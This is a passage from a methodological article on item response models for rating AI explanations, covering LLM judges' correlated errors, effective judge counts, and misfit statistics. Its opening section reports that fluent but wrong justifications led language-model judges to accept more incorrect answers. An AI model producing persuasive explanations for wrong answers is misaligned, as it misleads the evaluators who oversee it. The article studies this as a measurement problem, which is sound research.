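Judges accepted more correct and more incorrect answers when given explanations. Acceptance rose from about 67% to 78% with a plain justification, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Without an answer key, researchers would have seen only the rise in acceptance and might have concluded that the explanations helped.

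Plain justifications raised the log-odds of a correct verdict by about 0.75 when the answer was right and lowered them by about 0.56 when it was wrong. The average gain was only 0.10, compared with a shift toward acceptance of about 0.65. In their own analysis, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, Cai and colleagues found a clear shift toward acceptance but no clear change in how well judges told right answers from wrong ones.

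The shift appeared in 12 of the 14 judges. With a plain justification, InternVL3.5-8B rejected 10.4% of wrong answers, down from 41.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7%, up from 61.5%. A model fitted only to verdicts given with explanations could detect some of this difference between the judges, but it could not recover the average shift or show that the shift did harm. Cai and colleagues needed verdicts without explanations to measure the average shift, and known answers to show the harm.

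People and model raters have similar preferences. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Mixing human and model raters therefore doesn't guarantee that their biases will cancel.

Known answers are the most direct remedy, but researchers have them only for some cases, and those may be easier than the cases they care about. To test faithfulness, they need to know the AI system's actual reasons. They could, for example, train an image classifier to rely on a watermark and ask raters to score a fluent explanation that attributes the classifier's output to the animal's shape. If the false explanation scores as well as a true one, the ratings do not measure faithfulness.

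Planted false explanations have to be as plausible as real ones. Cai and colleagues also tried explanations taken from a different question in the same field. These made all 14 judges more likely to reject the answer and raised the rejection of right answers by 30.7 points. A researcher who planted only mismatched explanations would conclude that the judges were hard to fool. Empty explanations that gave no specific support also moved judges slightly toward rejection, which suggests that the plausible content, rather than the mere presence of an explanation, persuaded them.

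### Priors do not add evidence

Bayesian models start with a prior for every parameter, so they return estimates even for parameters the data don't determine. Suppose the ratings show only that quality minus difficulty is exactly 1 for some explanation. If the priors for quality and difficulty are both bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model estimates a quality of 0.5 and a difficulty of −0.5. If we narrow the prior for difficulty to a standard deviation of 0.5, the same ratings give a quality of 0.8 and a difficulty of −0.2.

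The problem shows up in the uncertainty of the quality estimate. With equal priors, the estimate's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71 and stays there, even with a million ratings. Researchers can also check for the problem by refitting the model with different priors. An estimate depends mostly on the prior if it changes with the prior or does not get more precise as ratings accumulate.

Priors are harmless when they only set arbitrary conventions, such as the zero and unit of a scale. Patel and colleagues set both with penalties on large values, which work like priors. In the two-rater example, by contrast, a prior that favors equally accurate raters would lead to the solution in which both are right 80% of the time rather than the one in which one rater is perfect. That may be a sensible guess, but a report should present it as an assumption.

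### A design that separates all three

A study of verdicts can combine these remedies. Suppose researchers want to compare explanation methods A and B using 12 raters and 60 questions with known answers. For each question, they prepare a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and show each answer with no explanation, an explanation by A, or an explanation by B. They need to include wrong answers deliberately because AI systems rarely get easy questions wrong. Cai and colleagues added 70 deliberately wrong answers to easy questions for this reason.

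Each rater sees each question once, in one of its six versions, and two raters judge each version. The researchers draw new pairs for each question. If the same pairs always worked together, no two pairs would ever judge the same explanation. The researchers fix the scale by setting the raters' average skill to zero, and they use the versions without explanations as the zero point for explanation quality.

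Raters who judge the same version differ in skill or in how readily they accept answers. Versions without explanations show which questions are hard. Comparing versions of the same question shows what the explanations add. A method's quality is its average effect, across right and wrong answers, on the logit of a correct verdict.

The design requires 720 verdicts, 240 of them without an explanation. Two verdicts are too few to score a single explanation, so the design compares the two methods instead. It still assumes that effects are additive on the logit scale and that the planted wrong answers resemble real mistakes.

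| Version of each question | Raters | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no explanation | 2 | Rater skill and question difficulty when the answer is right |
| Wrong answer, no explanation | 2 | Rater skill and question difficulty when the answer is wrong |
| Right answer, explanation by A | 2 | How much A helps raters accept a right answer |
| Wrong answer, explanation by A | 2 | How much A misleads raters into accepting a wrong answer |
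| Right answer, explanation by B | 2 | How much B helps raters accept a right answer |
| Wrong answer, explanation by B | 2 | How much B misleads raters into accepting a wrong answer |

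## Precision with few ratings and raters who share errors

A design can separate explanation quality from rater severity and input difficulty and still give estimates too rough to use. Precision depends on the number of verdicts, how lopsided they are, and whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

### The standard error of a quality estimate

Suppose raters accept or reject one explanation, and we already know how severe each rater is. The maximum likelihood estimate of the explanation's quality is the value at which the expected number of acceptances (the sum of the raters' probabilities of accepting, p) equals the observed number.

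The observed number varies by chance, with a variance of Σp(1 − p). A small increase in quality raises each p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so the expected number rises by Σp(1 − p) times the increase. A chance error of one standard deviation in the count, √Σp(1 − p), therefore moves the quality estimate by √Σp(1 − p) / Σp(1 − p), which gives:

standard error = 1 / √Σp(1 − p)

With 90 verdicts and a 75% chance of acceptance in each, the sum is 90 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 16.9 and the standard error is about 0.24 logits. The 95% interval extends 0.48 logits either way, which corresponds to acceptance rates from 65% to 83%.

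If two explanations have 90 verdicts each, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.34. An observed gap has to exceed about 0.67 logits to be significant at the 5% level. The true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 1 logit, for an 80% chance of finding a significant gap.

| Verdicts per explanation | Standard error of quality | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
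| 10 | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 360 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

Detecting a difference of half a logit, such as between acceptance rates of 75% and 83%, takes about 360 verdicts per explanation. Liedeker and colleagues averaged 24 sets of ratings per explanation, although a rating on a scale carries more information than a yes or no. Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information when nearly all of them are the same. If raters accept an explanation 95% of the time, 90 verdicts give a standard error of 0.48 logits, twice as large as at 75%.

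Comparing methods is easier, because we can pool verdicts on many explanations. In the design with 12 raters and 60 questions, each method gets 240 verdicts. If 75% are correct, the standard error of the difference between the methods is about 0.21 logits, small enough to detect a gap of 0.6. But this assumes that a method helps equally on every question.

The formula also assumes that we know the raters' severities exactly. If all 90 verdicts came from one language model whose severity had a standard error of 0.4, the total standard error would be √(0.24² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.47. More verdicts from that model on the same explanation could not bring the total below 0.4.

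### Joint, marginal and Bayesian estimation

When severities and qualities are both unknown, the most direct method is *joint maximum likelihood*, which picks the values of all the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Its well-known flaw is that, on a test with two questions, it estimates the difference in difficulty between them as twice its true size, however many people take the test.

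The same thing happens when two raters accept or reject many explanations, such as the harsh and lenient raters from earlier, with severities of +1 and −1. Explanations that both accept or both reject get an infinite quality estimate and provide no information about the difference between the raters. The lenient rater accepts 88% of the explanations that exactly one of them accepts. The log odds of 88% are 2, which is the true gap in severity.

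Joint estimation also has to estimate a quality for each of these explanations. The expected number of acceptances has to be one, so the quality must lie midway between the two severities, at 0. The lenient rater accepts 88% of these explanations, which at quality 0 requires a severity of −2. By the same reasoning, the harsh rater's severity is +2. The estimated gap between the raters is therefore 4 logits instead of 2.

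Adding explanations doesn't reduce the inflation, because each brings another unknown quality with only two verdicts to estimate it. Adding raters does, since with L raters the estimates are inflated by a factor of roughly L/(L − 1), or about 11% for ten raters. *Conditional maximum likelihood* avoids the problem by using only the comparison in which quality cancels, but it requires equal slopes.

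*Marginal maximum likelihood* treats the qualities as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. The unknowns are then the severities and the curve's mean and spread, so their number does not grow with the number of explanations. In the two-rater example, this gives the correct gap of 2 if a bell curve describes the qualities well, which it may not if half the explanations are excellent and half are useless.

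*Bayesian estimation* returns a distribution for each parameter, not only a best value. The usual technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that the computation MCMC requires grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, which can make it impractical for millions of observations. A study with a few hundred explanations rarely has that problem.

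Bayesian estimates also treat explanations with few ratings differently. Suppose qualities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all raters have a severity of 0:

| Acceptances | Maximum likelihood estimate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 68 of 90 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The explanation with four acceptances out of five has a higher acceptance rate than the one with 68 out of 90 (80% against 76%), but its Bayesian estimate is lower. Five verdicts are weak evidence, so the estimate moves halfway back toward the average. This *shrinkage* reduces error on average and keeps explanations with a few lucky verdicts from filling the top of a ranking, but it also makes an outstanding explanation with five verdicts look ordinary. If one method is much better than another, each explanation's estimate should shrink toward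 its own method's average rather than the overall average.

Analysts can estimate the spread of the bell curve from the data instead of fixing it in advance, which makes the prior *hierarchical*. In a simulation accompanying *HBMIRT*, a program for fitting such models, hierarchical priors did better in small samples than weak priors or traditional maximum likelihood.

Slopes need priors even more. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that if all the stronger respondents get a question right and all the weaker ones get it wrong, the best-fitting slope is infinite. This is more likely with few respondents. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) estimated a difficulty and a slope for each question from only 24 yes-or-no results, and used bell-curve priors to keep the estimates finite.

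### Few respondents and many questions

An AI benchmark may have only a few dozen language models answering thousands of questions, whereas an exam may have thousands of test takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how having so few respondents affects the estimates. They took question parameters and distributions of language models' capability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three item response models. They knew the true values behind the simulated answers, so they could check every estimate against them.

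One study compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulation conditions: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, a neural network estimator, and variational inference, a faster approximation to Bayesian estimation. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could handle these benchmarks, but their question parameters and model rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve.

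In a study of explanations, the raters correspond to the models and the explanations to the questions. Size is mostly not a problem, since these datasets are small enough for the slower estimators. Having few respondents is a more serious problem here than in benchmarking. Benchmark researchers mainly want to rank the models, each of which has answered thousands of questions, but researchers who study explanations usually want to measure the quality of each explanation, which only a few raters have judged.

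Rater severities can also depart from a bell curve. For example, a panel of five people and five language models may have two clusters of severities, and an estimator that assumes one bell curve will pull both toward the middle.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates, because leaving out one model at a time produced estimates that correlated highly with the originals. But each refit used 11 of the same 12 models, so high correlations are almost guaranteed. If 12 respondents each have a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its difficulty estimate is 0.67 logits, so a different set of 12 models could order the questions quite differently.

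With so few respondents, simpler models often predict better. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) hid 10% of the results from nine language models and fitted several item response models to the rest to predict them. In three of four question categories, models with varying slopes or several skills fitted the visible results better than the Rasch model but predicted the hidden ones worse. In the fourth, a model with varying slopes and a guessing floor predicted them better. For a panel of nine raters, this suggests starting with equal slopes and testing more complex models on held-out ratings before adopting them.

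Researchers can check precision for their own design with a *parameter recovery study*. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes one for language models that grade students' answers. It treats the estimated abilities and difficulties as true, calculates each grader's chance of being right on each answer, simulates new results, refits the model and compares the new estimates with the old ones. One simulated dataset can mislead, so *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 per condition. A recovery study shows how precise the estimates would be if the model were correct, but it cannot reveal whether the real raters share errors, because the simulated errors follow the model's assumptions.

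### Ten ratings of one explanation

If ten raters score a single explanation by method A, we learn a lot about that explanation but not much about the method, which might have done far better or worse on another input. A many-facet model doesn't account for this if its quality term belongs to the method, because it calculates the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of all the ratings as if each were for a different explanation.

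If a method has J explanations with R ratings each, and we measure quality and ratings on the same scale, the variance of its estimated average quality is:

(variance between explanations) / J + (variance between ratings of the same explanation) / (J × R)

More ratings per explanation reduce only the second term. In the following table, both variances are 1. The last column shows the sum of the variances divided by the total number of ratings, which treats every rating as independent.

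| Ratings | Standard error | If every rating were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 explanation, 10 ratings | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 explanations, 2 ratings each | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 explanations, 1 rating each | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 explanations, 10 ratings each | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Ten more raters per explanation would barely reduce the standard error in the bottom row. With ten explanations, it cannot fall below 0.32 however many raters are added, although a calculation that assumes independent rater errors would have it approach zero.

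Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, corrected this with an extra layer. They wrote about students answering exam questions; here, a method replaces the student and its explanations replace the answers. Each explanation has an unobserved *ideal rating*, the score that an unbiased and perfectly consistent rater would give. The ideal ratings depend on the method's quality through a Rasch-type model. The observed ratings depend only on the ideal rating and the rater, so ten ratings of one explanation mainly help estimate one ideal rating. The standard error of the method's estimated quality can't be smaller than it would be if we knew all the ideal ratings.

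Each rater has a bias and a spread, both in points on the rating scale. The spread lets the model give less weight to inconsistent raters. When the ideal rating is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a rater with a bias of −0.25 and a spread of 0.72 would give a 3 in 52% of cases, a 2 in 32% and a 4 in 12%. A rater with a bias of −0.07 and a spread of 0.43 would give a 3 in 87% of cases.

Patz and colleagues simulated 500 students, five questions and three raters who scored everything, then fitted both models. The hierarchical model's 95% intervals contained the true value for 19 of the 20 parameters describing the questions, and the many-facet model's for about half. For the student of median ability, the intervals were:

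| | 95% interval for ability | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet model | −1.36 to −0.10 | 1.26 |
| Hierarchical rater model | −2.03 to 0.15 | 2.18 |

Both intervals contain the true value of −0.13, though the many-facet interval barely does. For the weakest and strongest students, the many-facet intervals missed the truth by more than a logit, because inconsistent raters had pulled extreme scores toward the middle. Patz and colleagues generated the data from the hierarchical model, so that model was bound to do better. The simulation shows how much overconfidence to expect when ratings depend on each other in this way. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) also found that the hierarchical model was consistently more accurate than a model without rater terms when each response had two ratings.

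Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, replied that the right model depends on how raters are meant to work. If they are independent experts with their own perspectives, each rating adds information and a many-facet model is appropriate. If they are "human scoring machines" who should all produce the same score, more ratings only check whether they do. Linacre acknowledges that in practice raters are told both to use their expertise and to agree with each other.

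Linacre's argument works for measuring a single explanation. It is weaker for comparing methods, because ten experts who read the same explanation have not seen how the method handles other inputs.

Linacre also criticizes the bell curve around the ideal rating. For a very lenient rater, the curve can peak above the top of the scale. The model discards the probability above the top score instead of adding it to that score, which makes lenient raters look even more lenient and severe raters more severe.

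The ideal rating is in effect a consensus of the raters who scored the explanation, so the hierarchical model does not correct for preferences they all share.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose the errors of n judges all have the same variance, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is:

(variance / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent judges would have only the first factor. The correlated judges are therefore worth this many independent ones:

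effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. A standard error computed as if they were independent is too small by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 1.98, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models that err independently would also agree more than a third of the time. But this does not explain why the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after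 Kim and colleagues accounted for developer.

Three studies measured correlations directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and scored them against the majority of 100 human labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

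| Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*: three models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The forecasting figure is probably too high as a guide to explanation ratings, because some events are unforeseeable and all forecasters will be wrong about them together. The correlation for the three newest judges is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68, because they were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs and so made only about 30 errors each.

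Using judges from different developers helped little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was only 0.05 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak judges. The error correlation between frontier and open-weight models was 0.07, so adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

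A more independent panel can still give worse verdicts. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges, equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, reached 93.3%. The effective number of judges describes how much averaging reduces random error, so a panel of accurate judges can have a low effective number if its few errors fall on the same cases.

Judges' errors are correlated partly because everyone errs more on hard cases. Kohli estimated that if the nine judges made independent errors within each of three difficulty levels, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with ten levels. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not reflect what is hard for language models. If the models as a group apply a stricter definition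 of contradiction than the crowd did, that also counts as shared error. The correlation was 0.44 on a task with fixed right answers, so ambiguous labels can't be the only cause.

Kohli also reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors people because Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each item, so any mistakes that particular people tend to share would not show up.

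If researchers know the right answers, a model with a difficulty for each input can attribute shared errors to the input being hard for these judges. If they don't, the shared errors look like correct answers. In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 29 of those. The Dawid-Skene model was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote. On another dataset, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a majority vote.

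If ten judges all overrate the same explanation, the item response model gives a small standard error for its quality because it treats the ten ratings as independent evidence. Judges can also share a bias in severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol placed language models on a scale fixed by human ratings of hate speech, every model flagged comments more readily than the median person, so averaging more of those models would not move the result toward the human median.

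A simple safeguard is to treat each explanation or input, not each rating, as one observation. Hossain and colleagues tested this on samples of 100 pairs of responses in which one response was known to be better. When they pooled all ten judges' votes as independent, 79% of samples gave a significant difference. When they averaged the votes within each pair first, 52% did. The difference in quality was real, so the extra findings were not false, but the pooled test overstated the evidence. For item response models, the equivalent is to resample whole inputs with all their ratings, refit the model each time, and use the standard deviation of the estimates as the standard error. Resampling does not remove a bias that affects every input.

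Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted labels to measure the shared errors and choose a voting rule. On eight datasets of factual claims, their procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. Weighting the judges' votes better may therefore be less useful than finding a judge who makes different mistakes.

### Joint models of human and automatic scores

People are expensive but may not share the language models' errors, so many studies collect a few human ratings and many automatic ones. Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, combined the two for exam answers. In their model, the human score follows a two-parameter model, and the automatic score is a copy of the human score with errors. The errors have two rates, which researchers estimate from answers with both kinds of score:

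P(automatic yes) = false-yes rate + (1 − false-yes rate − false-no rate) × P(human yes)

One of the two scoring programs they tested had average rates of 20.4% for a false yes and 9.7% for a false no. An automatic judge with these rates would accept about 20% of the explanations that people would never accept and 90% of those they would always accept. If people would accept an explanation half the time, the judge would accept it 55% of the time. Near that midpoint, an automatic verdict carries about half as much information about quality as a human verdict, so replacing 90 human verdicts would take about 180 automatic ones. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but running the same judge twice on the same explanation may repeat the error.

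In simulations, Bengs and colleagues found that ignoring a high false-yes rate inflated ability estimates by about 0.3 logits, and the joint model removed most of this bias. But on tests of up to 50 questions, the simpler model that ignored the errors had less total error. The correction makes each estimate less precise, and when there are few answers per person, this adds more error than the reduction in bias removes. The same trade-off would apply to explanations with a few dozen automatic verdicts each.

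They also tested the model on eight reading questions from the 2012 PISA exam, with data from 9,433 German students. Across the whole test sample, the correction barely changed the correlation between ability estimates from the second program's scores and those from human scores, which was 0.848 before and 0.852 after. Among students with at least one scoring error, the correlation rose from 0.235 to 0.421, but identifying those students requires people to score their answers. The estimates based on human scores were also imprecise, with a reliability of 0.584.

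The false-yes rate depended on the student's ability for seven of the eight questions, which violates an assumption of the simple version of the model. Bengs and colleagues therefore tried a version in which error rates vary with ability. It needed at least 1,000 students in simulations, and on the real data it made the bias worse for both programs. A language model rating explanations may similarly be more likely to accept a bad explanation that is nearly right than one that is obviously wrong. A hundred doubly rated explanations would be too few to estimate that pattern well.

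A joint model of this kind treats the human score as correct, so it counts every disagreement as the automatic judge's mistake. Bengs and colleagues suggest treating both kinds of score as evidence that may be wrong. The Dawid-Skene and hierarchical rater models can do this, but when several language models share an error, the estimate may follow their scores rather than the score of a single person who is right.

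## Finding misfit in the residuals

Standard errors show how precise the estimates are if the model is correct. Analysts test whether it is by comparing each rating with the one the fitted model predicts. The difference is the *residual*, and *misfit* is a pattern of residuals that would rarely occur if the model were correct.

A wrong verdict is more surprising on an easy input than on a hard one. Analysts therefore divide each residual by its expected standard deviation, which gives the *standardized residual*:

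z = (observed − expected) / √(expected variance)

For a verdict that counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the expected value is p, the predicted chance of being right, and the variance is p(1 − p). If p is 0.95, a wrong verdict gives:

z² = (0 − 0.95)² / (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.9025 / 0.0475 = 19

When the model predicts a right verdict with probability p = 0.95, the squared standardized residual z² is about 0.05 for a right verdict and 19 for a wrong one. If the model fits, 5% of these verdicts should be wrong, so z² averages 0.05 × 19 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 1. The average is 1 for every value of p, so easy and hard inputs can go into the same summary.

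The z² values are usually summarized in two ways. *Outfit* is their plain average, so the wrong verdict above adds 19 to the sum. *Infit* weights each z² by the verdict's expected variance, which is the same as dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the expected variances. The same wrong verdict adds only 0.90 to the numerator of infit, less than four verdicts on inputs with a 50% chance of success add together.

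Suppose a rater judges ten easy inputs, with p at 0.95, and ten harder ones, with p at 0.5. The harder inputs give a z² of 1 whether the rater is right or wrong, so only the easy ones make a difference:

| Wrong verdicts on easy inputs | Chance if the model is correct | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 32% | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.42 | 1.45 |

### How large is too large?

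The usual cut-offs for mean-square fit values come from *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* (Linacre, 2002). Values from 0.5 to 1.5 are good for measurement, values from 1.5 to 2 add little but do no harm, and values above 2 distort the results. Values below 0.5 mean that the ratings are too predictable, which can make them look more reliable than they are. *Reasonable mean-square fit values* (Wright and Linacre, 1994) suggests a range of 0.4 to 1.2 for judges who are encouraged to agree.

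These cut-offs ignore sample size. In the example, a rater who fits the model perfectly still has a 9% chance of an outfit above 2, so we should expect about one false alarm on a panel of 12 such raters. With a lot of data, the cut-offs are too lax. *Residual-based Item Fit Statistics*, a textbook chapter, simulated 2,000 people whose answers followed the Rasch model, and about 95% of the outfit values fell between 0.92 and 1.08. An outfit of 1.3 would be strong evidence of misfit there, but it falls within the usual cut-offs.

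No model is exactly right, so with enough data a significance test will reject any of them. Wright and Linacre therefore prefer to measure the size of the misfit, on a scale where 1.2 means 20% more noise than the model predicts. In *Rasch Power Analysis*, Linacre (2003) describes a compromise, testing whether the value is above 1.5 instead of whether it differs from 1.

A better solution is to calculate cut-offs for each study. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* (Johansson, 2025) simulates new answers from the fitted model many times, refits the model each time and records the range of infit and outfit values. A value from the real data outside that range suggests misfit. Johansson tested this on simulated exams in which one of 20 questions measured something different from the rest. With 250 respondents, infit detected that question in 96.6% of samples if its difficulty matched the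 respondents' average ability, but in only 70.6% if it was 2 logits easier. Outfit did worse throughout. With 1,000 respondents or more, the method also flagged too many questions that did fit the model.

Studies of explanations will miss more misfit than this, because they rarely have 250 raters per explanation or 250 explanations per rater. Johansson also warns that most software calculates residuals from estimated abilities, which can make the fit statistics unreliable with as few as 200 respondents.

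The values for different raters are also linked because their average is usually close to 1 by construction, so one very noisy rater makes the others look too predictable. Johansson advises removing the noisiest case first and refitting before judging the rest.

### What misfit can mean

Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, calculated both values for typical answer patterns on 16 questions. Here the questions are inputs, in order from easiest to hardest, and 1 is a right verdict:

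| Verdicts | Possible cause | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110110110100000 | Nothing unusual | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1111111000000001 | A lucky guess | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 0111111110000000 | A careless slip | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1111000011110000 | Special knowledge | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1010101010101010 | Answering by habit | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 0000000011111111 | Reversed answers | 12.6 | 4.3 |
| 1111111100000000 | Too regular | 0.3 | 0.5 |

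A single guess or slip raises outfit but not infit. Both rise when a rater misreads the rubric and takes 1 as the worst score instead of the best. Special knowledge, such as a doctor's when some inputs are medical, shows up only weakly, and only in infit.

A rater who overuses the extreme categories of a rating scale looks noisy, and one who overuses the middle categories looks too predictable. Wright (1991), in *Diagnosing Misfit*, adds that judges who seem unanimous may be colluding. Language models that are near-copies of each other could produce the same pattern.

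Misfit can mean that an explanation helps some raters and not others. Suppose equal numbers of novices (skill −1) and experts (skill +1) judge an input of difficulty 0, and the explanation raises one group's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. Whichever group it helps, half of all the verdicts are right, so the Rasch model estimates the explanation's quality as 0.

| | Novices right | Experts right | Infit and outfit |
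|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the Rasch model | 27% | 73% | 1 |
| Helps experts, misleads novices | 12% | 88% | 0.65 |
| Helps novices, misleads experts | 50% | 50% | 1.54 |

An explanation that helps experts and misleads novices makes the verdicts more predictable from skill, and its fit statistic of 0.65 is within the customary cut-offs. To detect the problem, we have to average the residuals within each group, which shows that experts are right 15 points more often than predicted and novices 15 points less often. The pattern would be easy to miss with ten raters per group, because chance moves each figure by about 14 points, compared with about 5 points with 90 raters per group.

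If an input is so ambiguous that skilled raters do no better on it than anyone else, both groups are right half the time and infit is again 1.54, as in the last row. When an input has only one explanation, we cannot tell from infit whether the input or the explanation caused the misfit. When it has several explanations and the verdicts misfit for all of them, the input is the more likely cause.

An improbable pattern is not always harmful. *Person Fit Statistics* argues that misfit matters to the extent that it disturbs the estimates. Linacre tests this by deleting the suspect ratings, refitting the model and seeing how far the estimates move.

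### Residuals that move together

Infit and outfit describe one rater, explanation or input at a time, so they can miss raters who make the same mistakes. To find them, psychometricians use *Q3*, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. It is the correlation between two sets of residuals, such as two raters' residuals across the explanations they both judged. If the model has captured everything the raters have in common, one rater's residual should not help predict the other's.

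Q3 also works for pairs of criteria. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for a high value. The two criteria may measure nearly the same thing, as "clear" and "easy to follow" do, or the ratings may have more than one dimension. If raters score explanations on clarity, fluency, accuracy and completeness, but the model estimates only one quality for each explanation, the residuals for clarity and fluency may rise and fall together, as may those for accuracy and completeness, while correlations between the two pairs are negative. In both cases, the ratings contain less independent evidence than the model assumes, so the estimates look more reliable than they are.

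Q3 is not centered on zero, even when the model is correct. Maximum likelihood matches an explanation's expected total to its observed one, so its raters' residuals add up to zero. If one rater's residual is positive, the others' must be negative on balance. With n raters whose residuals vary equally, the average correlation has to be −1/(n − 1):

| Raters per explanation | Average Q3 |
|---|---|
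| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 20 | −0.05 |

With two raters, Q3 is always −1 and contains no information. With five, the average is −0.25, so even a value of 0 is 0.25 above it. Christensen and colleagues found published cut-offs ranging from 0.1 to 0.7, often without justification, and showed by simulation that no single cut-off suits all studies. They recommend comparing each value with the average and simulating the model to see how large a gap can arise by chance. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) flags pairs that differ from the average by more than 0.2, and notes that passing this check does not prove independence.

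On AI benchmarks, most residual correlations between pairs of questions are small. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that the correlation was more than 0.2 above the average for about 1% of question pairs on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Shared templates or topics probably explain these higher correlations.

Rubric criteria are more likely to overlap. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) checks each pair of criteria by estimating quality from all the others, so that neither criterion in the pair affects the estimate. It still found that Q3, the correlation between the pair's residuals, was biased with 48 responses, so it used simulated values as the reference. Pairs with a Q3 well above the reference count as redundant. When a check finds dependence, the usual corrections for shared errors apply, such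 as resampling whole inputs.

Evidence for a single dimension does not show that every rater uses it in the same direction. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out that a one-factor model can fit well even if some of its slopes are negative. A rater who uses the scale backwards would fit such a model perfectly.

### Simulating the ratings again

The dentists' labels were tested with a *posterior predictive check*, which compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The check can test any feature of the data, such as the number of unanimous votes. Each simulation uses a different plausible set of parameters from a Bayesian fit. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the feature is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0.5 indicates a good fit, and a value near 0 or 1 a bad one.

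The check should use a feature that the model has no parameter for, because a model will nearly always reproduce a feature that it has a parameter for. The Dawid-Skene model leaves out case difficulty, so the natural feature to check is the spread of votes per case.

Take the earlier example of five raters who are each right on 98% of easy cases and 62% of hard ones, now with 100 cases of each kind. Half of the true labels are yes, and errors are equally common on both labels. If we fit a simple Dawid-Skene model with one accuracy for everyone, the best estimate is about 83%, and the votes compare as follows:

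| Vote | Cases in the data | Cases the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100 | 81 |
| 4 to 1 | 44 | 81 |
| 3 to 2 | 56 | 38 |

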